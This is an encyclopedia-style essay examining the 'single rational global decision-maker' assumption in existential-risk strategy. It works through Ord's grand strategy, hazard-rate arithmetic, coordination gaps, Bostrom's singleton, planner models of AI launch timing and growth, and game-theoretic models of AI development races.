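# The assumption of a single rational global decision-maker in existential risk strategy

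## What it means to treat the world as one decision-maker

Writers on existential risk often make the single-decision-maker assumption: they ask what humanity should do, and answer as if humanity were one actor that could choose among options and carry out its choice. A prominent example is the "grand strategy for humanity" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the concept to the early twenty-first century. The forum post *What is existential security?* reproduces much of Ord's strategy, which has three phases. Humanity first brings existential risk down and keeps it down, a condition Ord calls existential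 security. It then takes its time over a "Long Reflection" about which future would be best, and finally sets about achieving that future.

Humanity is the only actor in this plan, which Ord knows is an idealisation. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, an essay from the same year as the book, Ord (2020) grants that thinking this way can feel unnatural "because humanity is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. Ord argues that the same is true of every collective, yet people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He uses this perspective to ask "what we could accomplish if we act together". The caveat is easily lost. A reviewer in the Church Times, for example, reports simply that Ord treats humanity as a coherent agent.

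Comparing humanity to a company or a country supports talk of humanity's interests more than talk of its *choices*, and Ord moves between the two. Humanity plainly has interests in Ord's sense, since extinction would be a loss to nearly everyone. But a company also has a board that can sign contracts and dismiss a manager who ignores them, and a country has a government, so each has someone whose job is to act on its interests. In the 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord says that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". This could mean that most of the danger comes from human action, which Ord's estimates support: about one in 10,000 per century for natural risks, against roughly one in six over the coming century for emerging risks such as engineered pandemics and AI. (These are Ord's own judgements, and Ord does not expect every reader to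 share them.) If it means that someone is able to direct what humanity does, the estimates don't support it.

### The hazard rate

The idea of a single actor is appealing partly because of how the chance of survival falls over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. With a constant hazard rate of $h$ per century, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is $(1-h)^n$. Even a hazard rate of 1% per century, Ord's example, gives humanity only another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 centuries.

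Now let the hazard shrink by a tenth each century, so that it runs 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots \approx 0.905.$$

The hazards in this series add up to only 10%, however long it runs, so the product never approaches zero. *What is existential security?* adds that a small enough constant hazard would also suffice. For example, a hazard of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to a total risk of about 1% over a trillion years.

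Ord concludes that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which somebody would have to keep. A budget is a natural way to read the formula, which contains one number for the whole world and no term for who produced the risk.

### One chooser, rational choice, global reach

A single rational global decision-maker has to meet three conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold. One body must make the decision. That body must be rational, meaning that it has consistent aims and sound beliefs and follows through on what it decides. Its decision must also have global reach, meaning that it takes effect everywhere that matters.

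According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity lacks a settled seat of authority, explicit objectives and a deliberately designed control loop. This comes close to denying all three parts of the assumption, that the decision-maker is single, rational and global. Without a settled authority there is no single chooser, and explicit objectives are half of what rationality requires. Without a control loop (act, check the result, correct), neither follow-through nor global reach is secure.

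Real cases tend to meet only some of these conditions. A government might agree within itself, reason well and ban a dangerous kind of virus research at home. If a laboratory abroad carries on with the same experiments, the world's hazard rate may hardly change, because the government lacks only global reach. A world dictator would have that reach, but might want incompatible things or believe false reports from frightened subordinates. A world council whose rulings bound every state would also have it, and its members might all be perfectly rational, but if each voted for its own country's advantage, there would still be many decision-makers.

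*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economics paper about the gamble of deploying transformative AI, argues that the decision will probably fall to a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI laboratories. They may be unusually willing to run existential risks, or may feel that rivals leave them no alternative. "Humanity as a whole" would then accept more risk than the average or median human would. The evidence on these people's appetite for risk is thin, consisting of their public appearances and life stories, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. Even if there were just one such leader, who reasoned well and whose decision affected everybody, an analyst who computed the best choice from humanity's aims would still get the leader's decision wrong, because the leader would be pursuing different aims.

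*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) denies that humanity could have aims of its own to write down, on the ground that wars, trade disputes and competition for resources show the absence of any "unified utility function". (A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a consistent chooser picks the option with the highest expected number.) These conflicts show that there is more than one chooser, but they don't settle the partly mathematical question of whether some fair procedure could combine the opposing sides' preferences into one consistent ranking. Ord leaves that question open. In a passage of the "grand strategy" section that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, he allows that moral views may never converge, even after ideal reflection, and that humanity would then have to look for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives".

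### What one chooser leaves out

Economists use several terms to describe what happens when there is no single decision-maker. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that an actor doesn't take into account when choosing. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own.

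Suppose ten equal countries can each run a safety programme at a cost of 3. Each programme lowers the world's hazard rate by an amount worth 1 to every country, including the one that runs it. A single planner choosing for all ten would compare each programme's total benefit of 10 with its cost of 3 and run every programme, leaving each country 7 better off. A country deciding for itself compares a benefit of 1 with the same cost of 3 and does nothing. That is its best choice whatever the other nine do, so the only equilibrium has no programmes. Nine tenths of each programme's benefit goes to other countries and is therefore an externality. The coordination gap is the difference between the planner's outcome and the equilibrium, which here is 70 units across the ten countries.

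Every country in the example reasons correctly, so better reasoning would not close the gap. If a programme cost 0.5 instead of 3, there would be no gap, because all ten countries would choose to run it without a planner.

The interviewer Andy Fitch pointed out to Ord that safety from existential risk is a public good in this sense, that markets are poorly equipped to supply it, and that collective-action problems may discourage entire nations from acting. Ord replied that managing existential risk will take significant new institutions, though which ones would help most "remains to be seen". One suggestion was an official representative for future generations, perhaps with a seat in the US Senate or the House of Lords. This would change one country's aims but not the number of decision-makers. It might still help, because a country that counted its own descendants could value a programme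 at 4 instead of 1, and would then pay its cost of 3 without waiting for other countries.

### Benchmark, prediction, advice

The example uses a planner model, in which a single decision-maker sets policy for everyone to maximise a stated goal. There are many such models, and people use them for quite different purposes.

- Benchmark use states the best attainable outcome, with no claim that anyone will choose it: an economist works out what one planner would spend on safety in order to measure how far ten separate countries fall short.
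- Predictive use says what the world will do: a forecaster expects the world to halt a technology once its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, because halting would then be the sensible thing.
- Advisory use tells real actors what to do: a strategist calculates the best year for humanity to deploy a technology and urges one laboratory to wait until then.

The same calculation can serve as a benchmark, a prediction or advice, but each use needs different support. A benchmark requires the right goal and a correct list of what is feasible. A prediction requires the world to behave as the planner would. Advice requires a recipient who can act on it, and it must still be good advice when others ignore it. In the ten-country example, "run your programme" is correct for the planner, but a country that follows it alone pays 3 and gets back 1, a net loss of 2.

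Ord's wording fits more than one of these uses. Asking what people could accomplish together is a benchmark question. "I think that at the highest level we should adopt a strategy" is advice, although it is hard to say who it is for. In the conversation with Fitch, Ord puts "What should humanity do?" alongside "What should I do?" and "What should my country do?", and doesn't suggest that it replaces them. Working out what the answer for humanity implies for a person or a country is a separate problem, and the example of the ten countries shows that this inference can go wrong.

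### Where the habit comes from

The planner comes from welfare economics, which judges outcomes by how well off they leave people. Its social planner is an imaginary official who knows everyone's preferences and everything the economy can produce, and who picks the allocation that scores highest on some measure of total welfare. In a 1928 article that influenced many later planner models, Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists mostly use the planner as a benchmark for judging markets. Philosophers who study the long-term future have adopted the same set-up. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that the best options available today are those that do most for the far future, concentrates on "a society deciding how to spend its resources". A society can be smaller than the world, so the single decision-maker in this version is not necessarily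 global.

In the rational-actor model of foreign policy analysis, the analyst treats a state as a unitary actor, with one set of aims and one will, and explains what its government did by finding the aim that would make the action sensible. Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis made the model famous, largely by comparing it with rival models. Business scholars treat firms in much the same way. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) traces the practice from Cournot's economics of 1838 to current research, and finds it in every model in standard introductions to industrial economics except principal-agent models, in which, for instance, an owner and a manager want different things.

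Both of these fields normally model several unitary actors. States face other states, and Cournot's firms compete with one another, so the analysis leaves out conflict within each actor but keeps conflict between them. Treating humanity as a single actor leaves no rivals, so it removes that conflict as well.

The remaining source is a pronoun. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), argues that every year of delay in settling the reachable universe forgoes an enormous number of lives worth living. Bostrom nevertheless draws the lesson, for standard utilitarians, that "we ought to maximize" the safety of technological development and not its pace, since what matters most is whether settlement ever happens. Who are "we"? The sentence is addressed to utilitarians, a small group who can at most nudge technology one way or the other. Maximising its safety sounds more like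 a job for whoever sets the course of technology, which is either humanity at large or nobody. (Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence again poses a question for one chooser.)

Turner (2020) observes in *Can Humanity be a "We"?* that environmental writers use "we" in the same way, saying that humanity is causing the problem and that "we" must rapidly fix it. One obstacle Turner lists is that the most developed countries caused most of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, while the effects will tend to fall most heavily on developing ones. Using "we" for both groups obscures the dispute between them.

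### The singleton

The assumption is easily confused with Bostrom's concept of a singleton, which is a way the world might one day be organised. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

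A world government is only one possible form of singleton, and it would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom also counts some arrangements with no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favoured one another and everyone else found it worthwhile to join. All of these arrangements would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race. The EA Forum entry on the term describes the requirement loosely, as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent".

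The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not, and points to the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence about the last step, to a singleton, because competition between neighbours drove some of the earlier growth and a singleton would have no neighbours. Bostrom calls the question open, and notes that better surveillance would make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography could make some kinds harder.

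The singleton hypothesis is a forecast, whereas the single-decision-maker assumption is a way of setting up a problem. An economist can use a planner as a benchmark while expecting the world to stay divided. Someone else can expect a singleton in a few centuries and still think it a mistake to analyse the present decade as if one existed. A singleton's arrival would not by itself make the whole assumption true. Bostrom's definition requires a single decision-maker with global reach, but not sound beliefs or sensible aims, and he says singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Proposals to create a singleton are a separate matter. Their supporters have to argue that the result would be worth the danger of getting there, which Bostrom thinks could be considerable if one nation tried to impose a singleton by force on a world with several strong powers.

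## Models with one chooser

A planner model of existential risk starts with a variable the planner controls, such as the launch date of a dangerous technology or the share of income spent on safety. The modeller specifies how that variable affects the hazard rate and how much the planner values each outcome, then solves for the best setting. At that setting, the benefit of slightly more caution usually equals the loss it would cause.

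### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) sets up this problem for AI far more capable than any human. It counts only the interests of people alive today, whereas *Astronomical Waste* also counts those of everyone who might live later.

Bostrom first considers a bare choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy whenever

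$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x < 1-\tfrac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

The limit is this high mostly because a successful launch is assumed to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of the population would pass the test, because 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40. A planner who maximises average life expectancy is indifferent between this and a 96% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but a heart patient consents for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

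The next model allows waiting. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from its starting value $p_0$ at a steady rate $k$, so that a launch at time $t$ carries the risk $P(t)=p_0e^{-kt}$. A person's expected remaining years are then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

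The first term is the time lived before launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors gives

$$m_1+kP=m_0(1-P), \quad\text{so}\quad P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}.$$

The planner should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to $P^*$, or at once if it is already lower.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, $k$ is about 0.105 and the threshold is $0.0243/0.130$, or about 19%. The risk falls to that level after 9.4 years. At that point, another year of waiting would add about 27.5 expected years per person by making the launch safer, plus the year itself, but would take away about 28.5 because some people would die before the launch. Waiting until then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately, though about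 a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

The wait is not very sensitive to the rate of safety progress in the middle of the range, but it shrinks at both ends:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

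When safety progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, only a short wait is needed. Bostrom finds this pattern across a wide range of starting risks, with long waits only where the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the worked example to about 11 years.

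An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), has much the same structure, but its planner aims for humanity to survive. The danger of waiting is therefore the background risk of some other existential catastrophe, not the ordinary deaths of individuals. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch equals that annual background risk, $h$. If launch risk falls as before, the threshold is $P^*=h/(h+k)$. With $h$ at 0.1% a year, the threshold is just under 1% and the wait is about 38 years. This is four times as long as in Bostrom's model, with the same technology and pace of safety research, because the average person in that model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while the background risk to humanity is far smaller.

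So even a world with one chooser would need to settle whose interests the chooser serves. (The old and the sick would generally want an earlier date than the young and healthy, as Bostrom points out.)

### The knob

Late in the paper, Bostrom says that the analysis has proceeded "as if the world had a knob for different dates". In reality nobody has full control over the timing, and different actors want different things. Attempts to reach the ideal date could also make matters worse, and he lists many ways a pause might backfire. Bostrom concludes that the models do not, on their own, imply any particular policy.

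This is a clear statement of benchmark use, but Bostrom then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a "possible practical upshot". The advice comes from a more elaborate model that divides the wait for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet deploy AGI. In the second, a finished system exists and its owners delay deploying it. Safety research goes fastest early in the second phase, when researchers can study the real system, so a planner often does best by hurrying through the first phase and then pausing for some months or a few years.

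The advice to develop AGI quickly assumes that the planner can pause before launching it. Suppose that in the worked case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, competition forces a launch as soon as AGI exists. If AGI arrives in five years, the risk at launch is 30%, well above the 19% threshold. The planner would want AGI to arrive later, since bringing it forward to year two would raise the risk to 40%. This is a problem of second best, in which a planner who can't meet one condition of the ideal policy may have to change every other part of it too. Bostrom, who discusses the issue under that heading, says the leading developer is currently a few months ahead. That may be enough for a short pause but is far less than the nine years the risk takes to fall to the threshold.

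Some of the analysis holds without a planner. A person with 40 years left who cared only about living longer and accepted the numbers in the worked case would prefer a launch in about nine years, regardless of who makes the decision. But the same figure is poor advice for a laboratory, because if it waits nine years and a rival launches after two, everyone faces the rival's 40% risk.

One way to make a planner model more useful to a real actor is to have the planner control less. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single regulator that controls how one frontier laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard rate and to keep the laboratory from falling more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a foreign rival. In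 the paper's main scenario, which uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

Without new safety research, the final AI model's hazard rate would be about 57 times the cap, so the laboratory needs to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, which nobody has measured, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the halvings take about 17 months in total. The two promises leave 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no allocation of computing power can keep both promises. Doing the safety research first and then following the normal development schedule requires somewhat higher productivity than that minimum, and at the lowest productivity for which this policy works, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

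Gan's regulator is at least a body that might exist, but the rival appears only as the 12-month deadline. A real rival might speed up if it saw the leader turn to safety, or it might copy the leader's published safety methods and become less dangerous. It would also create its own hazard, which the regulator's cap does not cover.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it rich but might kill everyone. In the main illustration, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A planner chooses how many years to run it, after which both the growth and the danger stop.

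Another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts this ratio at six, roughly its value in the United States. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much. How quickly it rises depends on a parameter $\gamma$, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

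When $\gamma=1$, the ratio reaches ten after consumption has grown by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and by then the cumulative risk of extinction is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 33%. When $\gamma=2$, the ratio reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

A small change in the planner's assumed preferences can therefore decide whether the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone or only a brief experiment with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports a similar threshold in a different planner model. When the equivalent parameter is above one, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI would speed up growth. The planner tolerates far more when the parameter is one or below. Jones also finds that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI lowers ordinary death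 rates, because the planner is then weighing lives against lives, as in Bostrom's model, rather than lives against consumption.

The stopping date makes sense only if one planner can make every country stop. If one country stops after four and a half years while everyone else continues for 40, its citizens forgo most of the growth and still face nearly all the risk.

Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is less demanding in this respect. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By a standard calculation, if preventing one death is worth around $10 million, as US regulators roughly assume, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most versions of the model, Jones finds that spending at least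 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if the planner gives no weight to future generations.

This planner could be the US government, because the argument is based on what people would pay to protect their own lives and doesn't require them to care about foreigners. But it also assumes that the spending works, and American money may do little about a dangerous system that someone builds elsewhere.

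### Less time at each level

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress may well make humanity's survival more likely. Their paper has gone through several versions, and the argument is simplest in the 2024 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*.

Suppose the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. The time the world spends at each level is one divided by the speed of progress, $\dot A$. Adding up the risk over all levels gives

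$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

and the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is $e^{-X}$. Imagine a dangerous stretch of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Crossing it in a century carries a 9.5% risk of catastrophe, and crossing it in half a century carries 4.9%. People living through the faster crossing might see the hazard rate climb more steeply and conclude that speed was making things worse, but the total would be lower. Stopping permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate makes catastrophe certain in the end.

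None of this requires a planner, because for a given hazard rate at each level, the sum is the same whether one government or two hundred produced the hazard.

The argument has two other conditions. First, the hazard rate must fall towards zero fast enough to keep $X$ finite. Otherwise, the world is doomed at any speed. Second, everything that affects the risk must speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks with calendar time, as $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, $X=2$ and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, $X$ is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

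The number of decision-makers matters for this second condition because a single planner would have no treaties to negotiate. Treaties and inspection systems are plausible examples of safety measures whose progress depends on calendar time, since governments may need just as many years to negotiate them however fast laboratories work.

The arithmetic also applies only to what Bostrom calls state risk, the danger of being at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level. If new technologies each carry a fixed chance of disaster, developing them faster doesn't change the total transition risk, but stopping lowers it.

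### A planner who gets richer

Many writers in this literature hope that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils", after which the hazard rate will fall, but the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that they mostly assert this without much defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the rate would fall because a rich enough planner would pay for safety, and this is the part of their theory that depends on a single chooser.

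In the 2024 version, technology $A$ sets the most that people could consume. The planner chooses the fraction $x$ that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1,$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale, $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving $x$ cuts it to a quarter. If the planner does both, consumption stays the same and the hazard rate halves. This option is always available when $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$.

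At first the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety. People are poor, so extra consumption is very valuable to them and the future is worth less. The planner therefore sets $x=1$ and lets the hazard rate rise with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, sacrificing consumption for safety becomes worthwhile, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for inequality, and many have applied it to pollution. In this model the chance of surviving forever is positive only if $\gamma$, the same parameter as in Jones's model, is greater than one. Otherwise the hazard rate either stops falling or falls too slowly.

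A simulation in the paper starts in 1949, puts today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year and has the planner discount the future at 2% a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65%. Jumping technology forward by ten years raises this by 0.7 percentage points. The direction is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner predict, but the effect is small, and they chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see. They also acknowledge an awkward feature of this simple version, that the planner spends nothing at all on safety until the hazard rate peaks. (A different hazard function would fix this.)

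The successive versions make different claims. In the 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner, then the sole author, argued that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds in the long run. He also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. In the 2024 abstract, acceleration typically increases risk only given "sufficiently extreme policy failures" or when speed is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, no longer mention policy failure in the abstract. They say that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below it there is no trade-off between consumption and safety.

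This more careful claim implies that growth can be too fast. People who want to slow AI down would like to know whether it is already moving faster than the safest rate. A passage from the 2025 text, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, gives one reason for an upper limit. If danger grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk.

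The newsletter nevertheless turns the paper into advice for executives: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." It mentions at one point that the wealth effect works only if policymakers respond rationally, but the advice omits that condition.

The model's formulas allow a rough test of how extreme one kind of policy failure would have to be. The test divides the planner's world into ten equal countries, each of which produces a tenth of the hazard and counts only its own citizens' losses. Each country therefore ignores nine tenths of the damage it does, and has to become much richer before it will pay for safety. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard rate rises for about 80 years longer than it does under the planner and peaks at around five times the planner's peak. The chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 10%.

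The Kuznets curve and the benefit of speed still hold in this divided world, because each country still becomes more careful as technology makes it richer, but the planner's 65% does not. These countries are also unusually peaceful, since they neglect one another but have nothing to gain from getting ahead.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised this last problem in response to the 2020 draft. He objected that the draft treats the world's policy on existential risk as the result of one collective decision about how to trade consumption against danger, which he called "assuming away approximately all of the problem".

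Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war and would keep no arsenals. Such a planner would also have responded to SARS by investing enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop Covid-19, and companies and countries developing AI would feel no competitive pressure to take risks at everyone else's expense. In Shulman's view, the level of consumption matters little while such conflicts remain. A country that fears conquest may keep paying for dangerous weapons however rich it becomes.

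Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on safety and that leaving out the many uncoordinated actors matters, but thought Shulman had identified the smaller part of the problem. Existential safety is a public good whose benefits spread across both countries and generations. Trammell reckoned that if the United States cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, it would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk. It would be willing to pay many orders of magnitude more if it cared only about what happened within its own borders but stopped discounting the future.

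Shulman replied that caring more about the future can make conflict worse. Someone who expects the winner of a struggle to shape the next million years has more reason to avoid a catastrophe, but also more reason to want to win. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preventive war on the grounds that totalitarianism might otherwise last. Shulman also thought that people alive today have enough reason to pay for safety, and that if governments could bargain effectively with one another, they would capture almost all of the benefit without special concern for later generations.

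Trammell accepted that patience might both help and hurt in an arms race, but still tentatively ranked arms races below the other two problems. Trammell was more worried about ordinary carelessness in pursuit of profit in AI and biotechnology. Shulman replied that a rational regulator of a global state, facing even a 1% chance of destroying society, would mobilise immense resources and delay the technology. Careless companies would then be easy to restrain, leaving a large problem of international coordination, along with governments' failures to understand risks or act in their own interest.

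Whether Shulman or Trammell is right about the size of the two gaps depends partly on the size of the risk. Jones's spending result supports Shulman where the danger is large and near, since a generation that cared only about itself would already want to spend 1% of GDP or more. Trammell's argument is much stronger for a risk of one in a million per year, because people alive today would gain little from preventing it and most of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

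The nuclear example is harder to answer because governments pay to create the danger, rather than just spending too little on safety. One could keep the planner and count weapons as part of the hazard that comes with technology, which would mean a higher $\alpha$ in the 2024 model. But if $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, the planner can no longer lower the hazard rate while keeping consumption constant, and catastrophe becomes unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. How far rivalry would raise $\alpha$ depends on how rivals respond to one another, which a model with a single planner leaves out.

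## Models with several rational actors

The simplest way to add rivals is to keep every actor rational and well informed but let each choose for itself. Suppose two AI laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each can develop its technology slowly or fast. They split the prize equally if they move at the same speed. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 2% when both go slowly, and speed raises it by different amounts in three versions of the game. The last three columns give each lab's expected payoff, which is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

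| Version | Risk if one goes fast | Risk if both do | Both slow | One fast, one slow | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 18% | 49 each | 72 and 18 | 41 each |
| Serious | 50% | 75% | 49 each | 40 and 10 | 12.5 each |
| Extreme | 80% | 96% | 49 each | 16 and 4 | 2 each |

The mild version is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by going fast whatever the other lab does. A fast lab gets a payoff of 72 instead of 49 against a slow rival, and 41 instead of 18 against a fast one. So both labs go fast and get 41, although both would prefer the 49 they would get if both went slow.

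In the serious version, each lab does best by matching the other. Against a slow rival, a lab earns 49 by going slowly and 40 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it earns 10 by going slowly and 12.5 by going fast. There are therefore two equilibria, one with both labs slow and one with both fast. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Going slowly is the better bet for a lab if there is more than a 22% chance that its rival will too.

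In the extreme version, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a promise or a treaty.

A planner would have the labs go slowly in all three versions, since the total of 98 is higher than any alternative. As a prediction of what the labs will do, this is wrong in the mild version and right in the extreme one, and in the serious one it depends on what the labs expect of each other. Advising one lab to go slowly while its rival races would leave it 23 worse off in the mild version, 2.5 worse off in the serious one, and 2 better off in the extreme one. The coordination gap is 16 in the mild version, either 0 or 73 in the serious one, and 0 in the extreme one, so it doesn't grow steadily with the danger.

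### Which game is it?

People who say that AI developers have no choice but to race usually have the mild version in mind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that they are probably wrong. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If winning is worth $W$, doom is a loss of $D$ and building leads to doom with probability $p$, then a side whose rival pauses will also prefer to pause when

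$$pD>(1-p)W,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because an actor can't lose to a rival who has paused.

Unless doom is certain, pausing is never the better reply to a rival who builds in this game, because the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. The author acknowledges in the comments that this would change if the loser's AI could also cause doom. The extreme version of the two-lab game depends on that kind of added danger.

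The formula uses each side's own estimates, so one optimist can lead both sides to go fast. Suppose one lab believes it is in the mild version and the other believes it is in the serious version. The optimist goes fast whatever the other lab does. The pessimist knows this and also goes fast, because 12.5 is more than 10, even though it believes there is a 75% chance of catastrophe.

### The original race model

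*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) is the usual starting point for later work. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity.

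Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if

$$s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A team that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy ($e=1$) can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If both teams minded losing half as much, the leader could choose 0.4.

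More teams make close races more likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by one third on average, and the average risk of disaster is 67% if the teams are bitter enemies. With five such teams, the average lead falls to one sixth and the risk rises to 83%.

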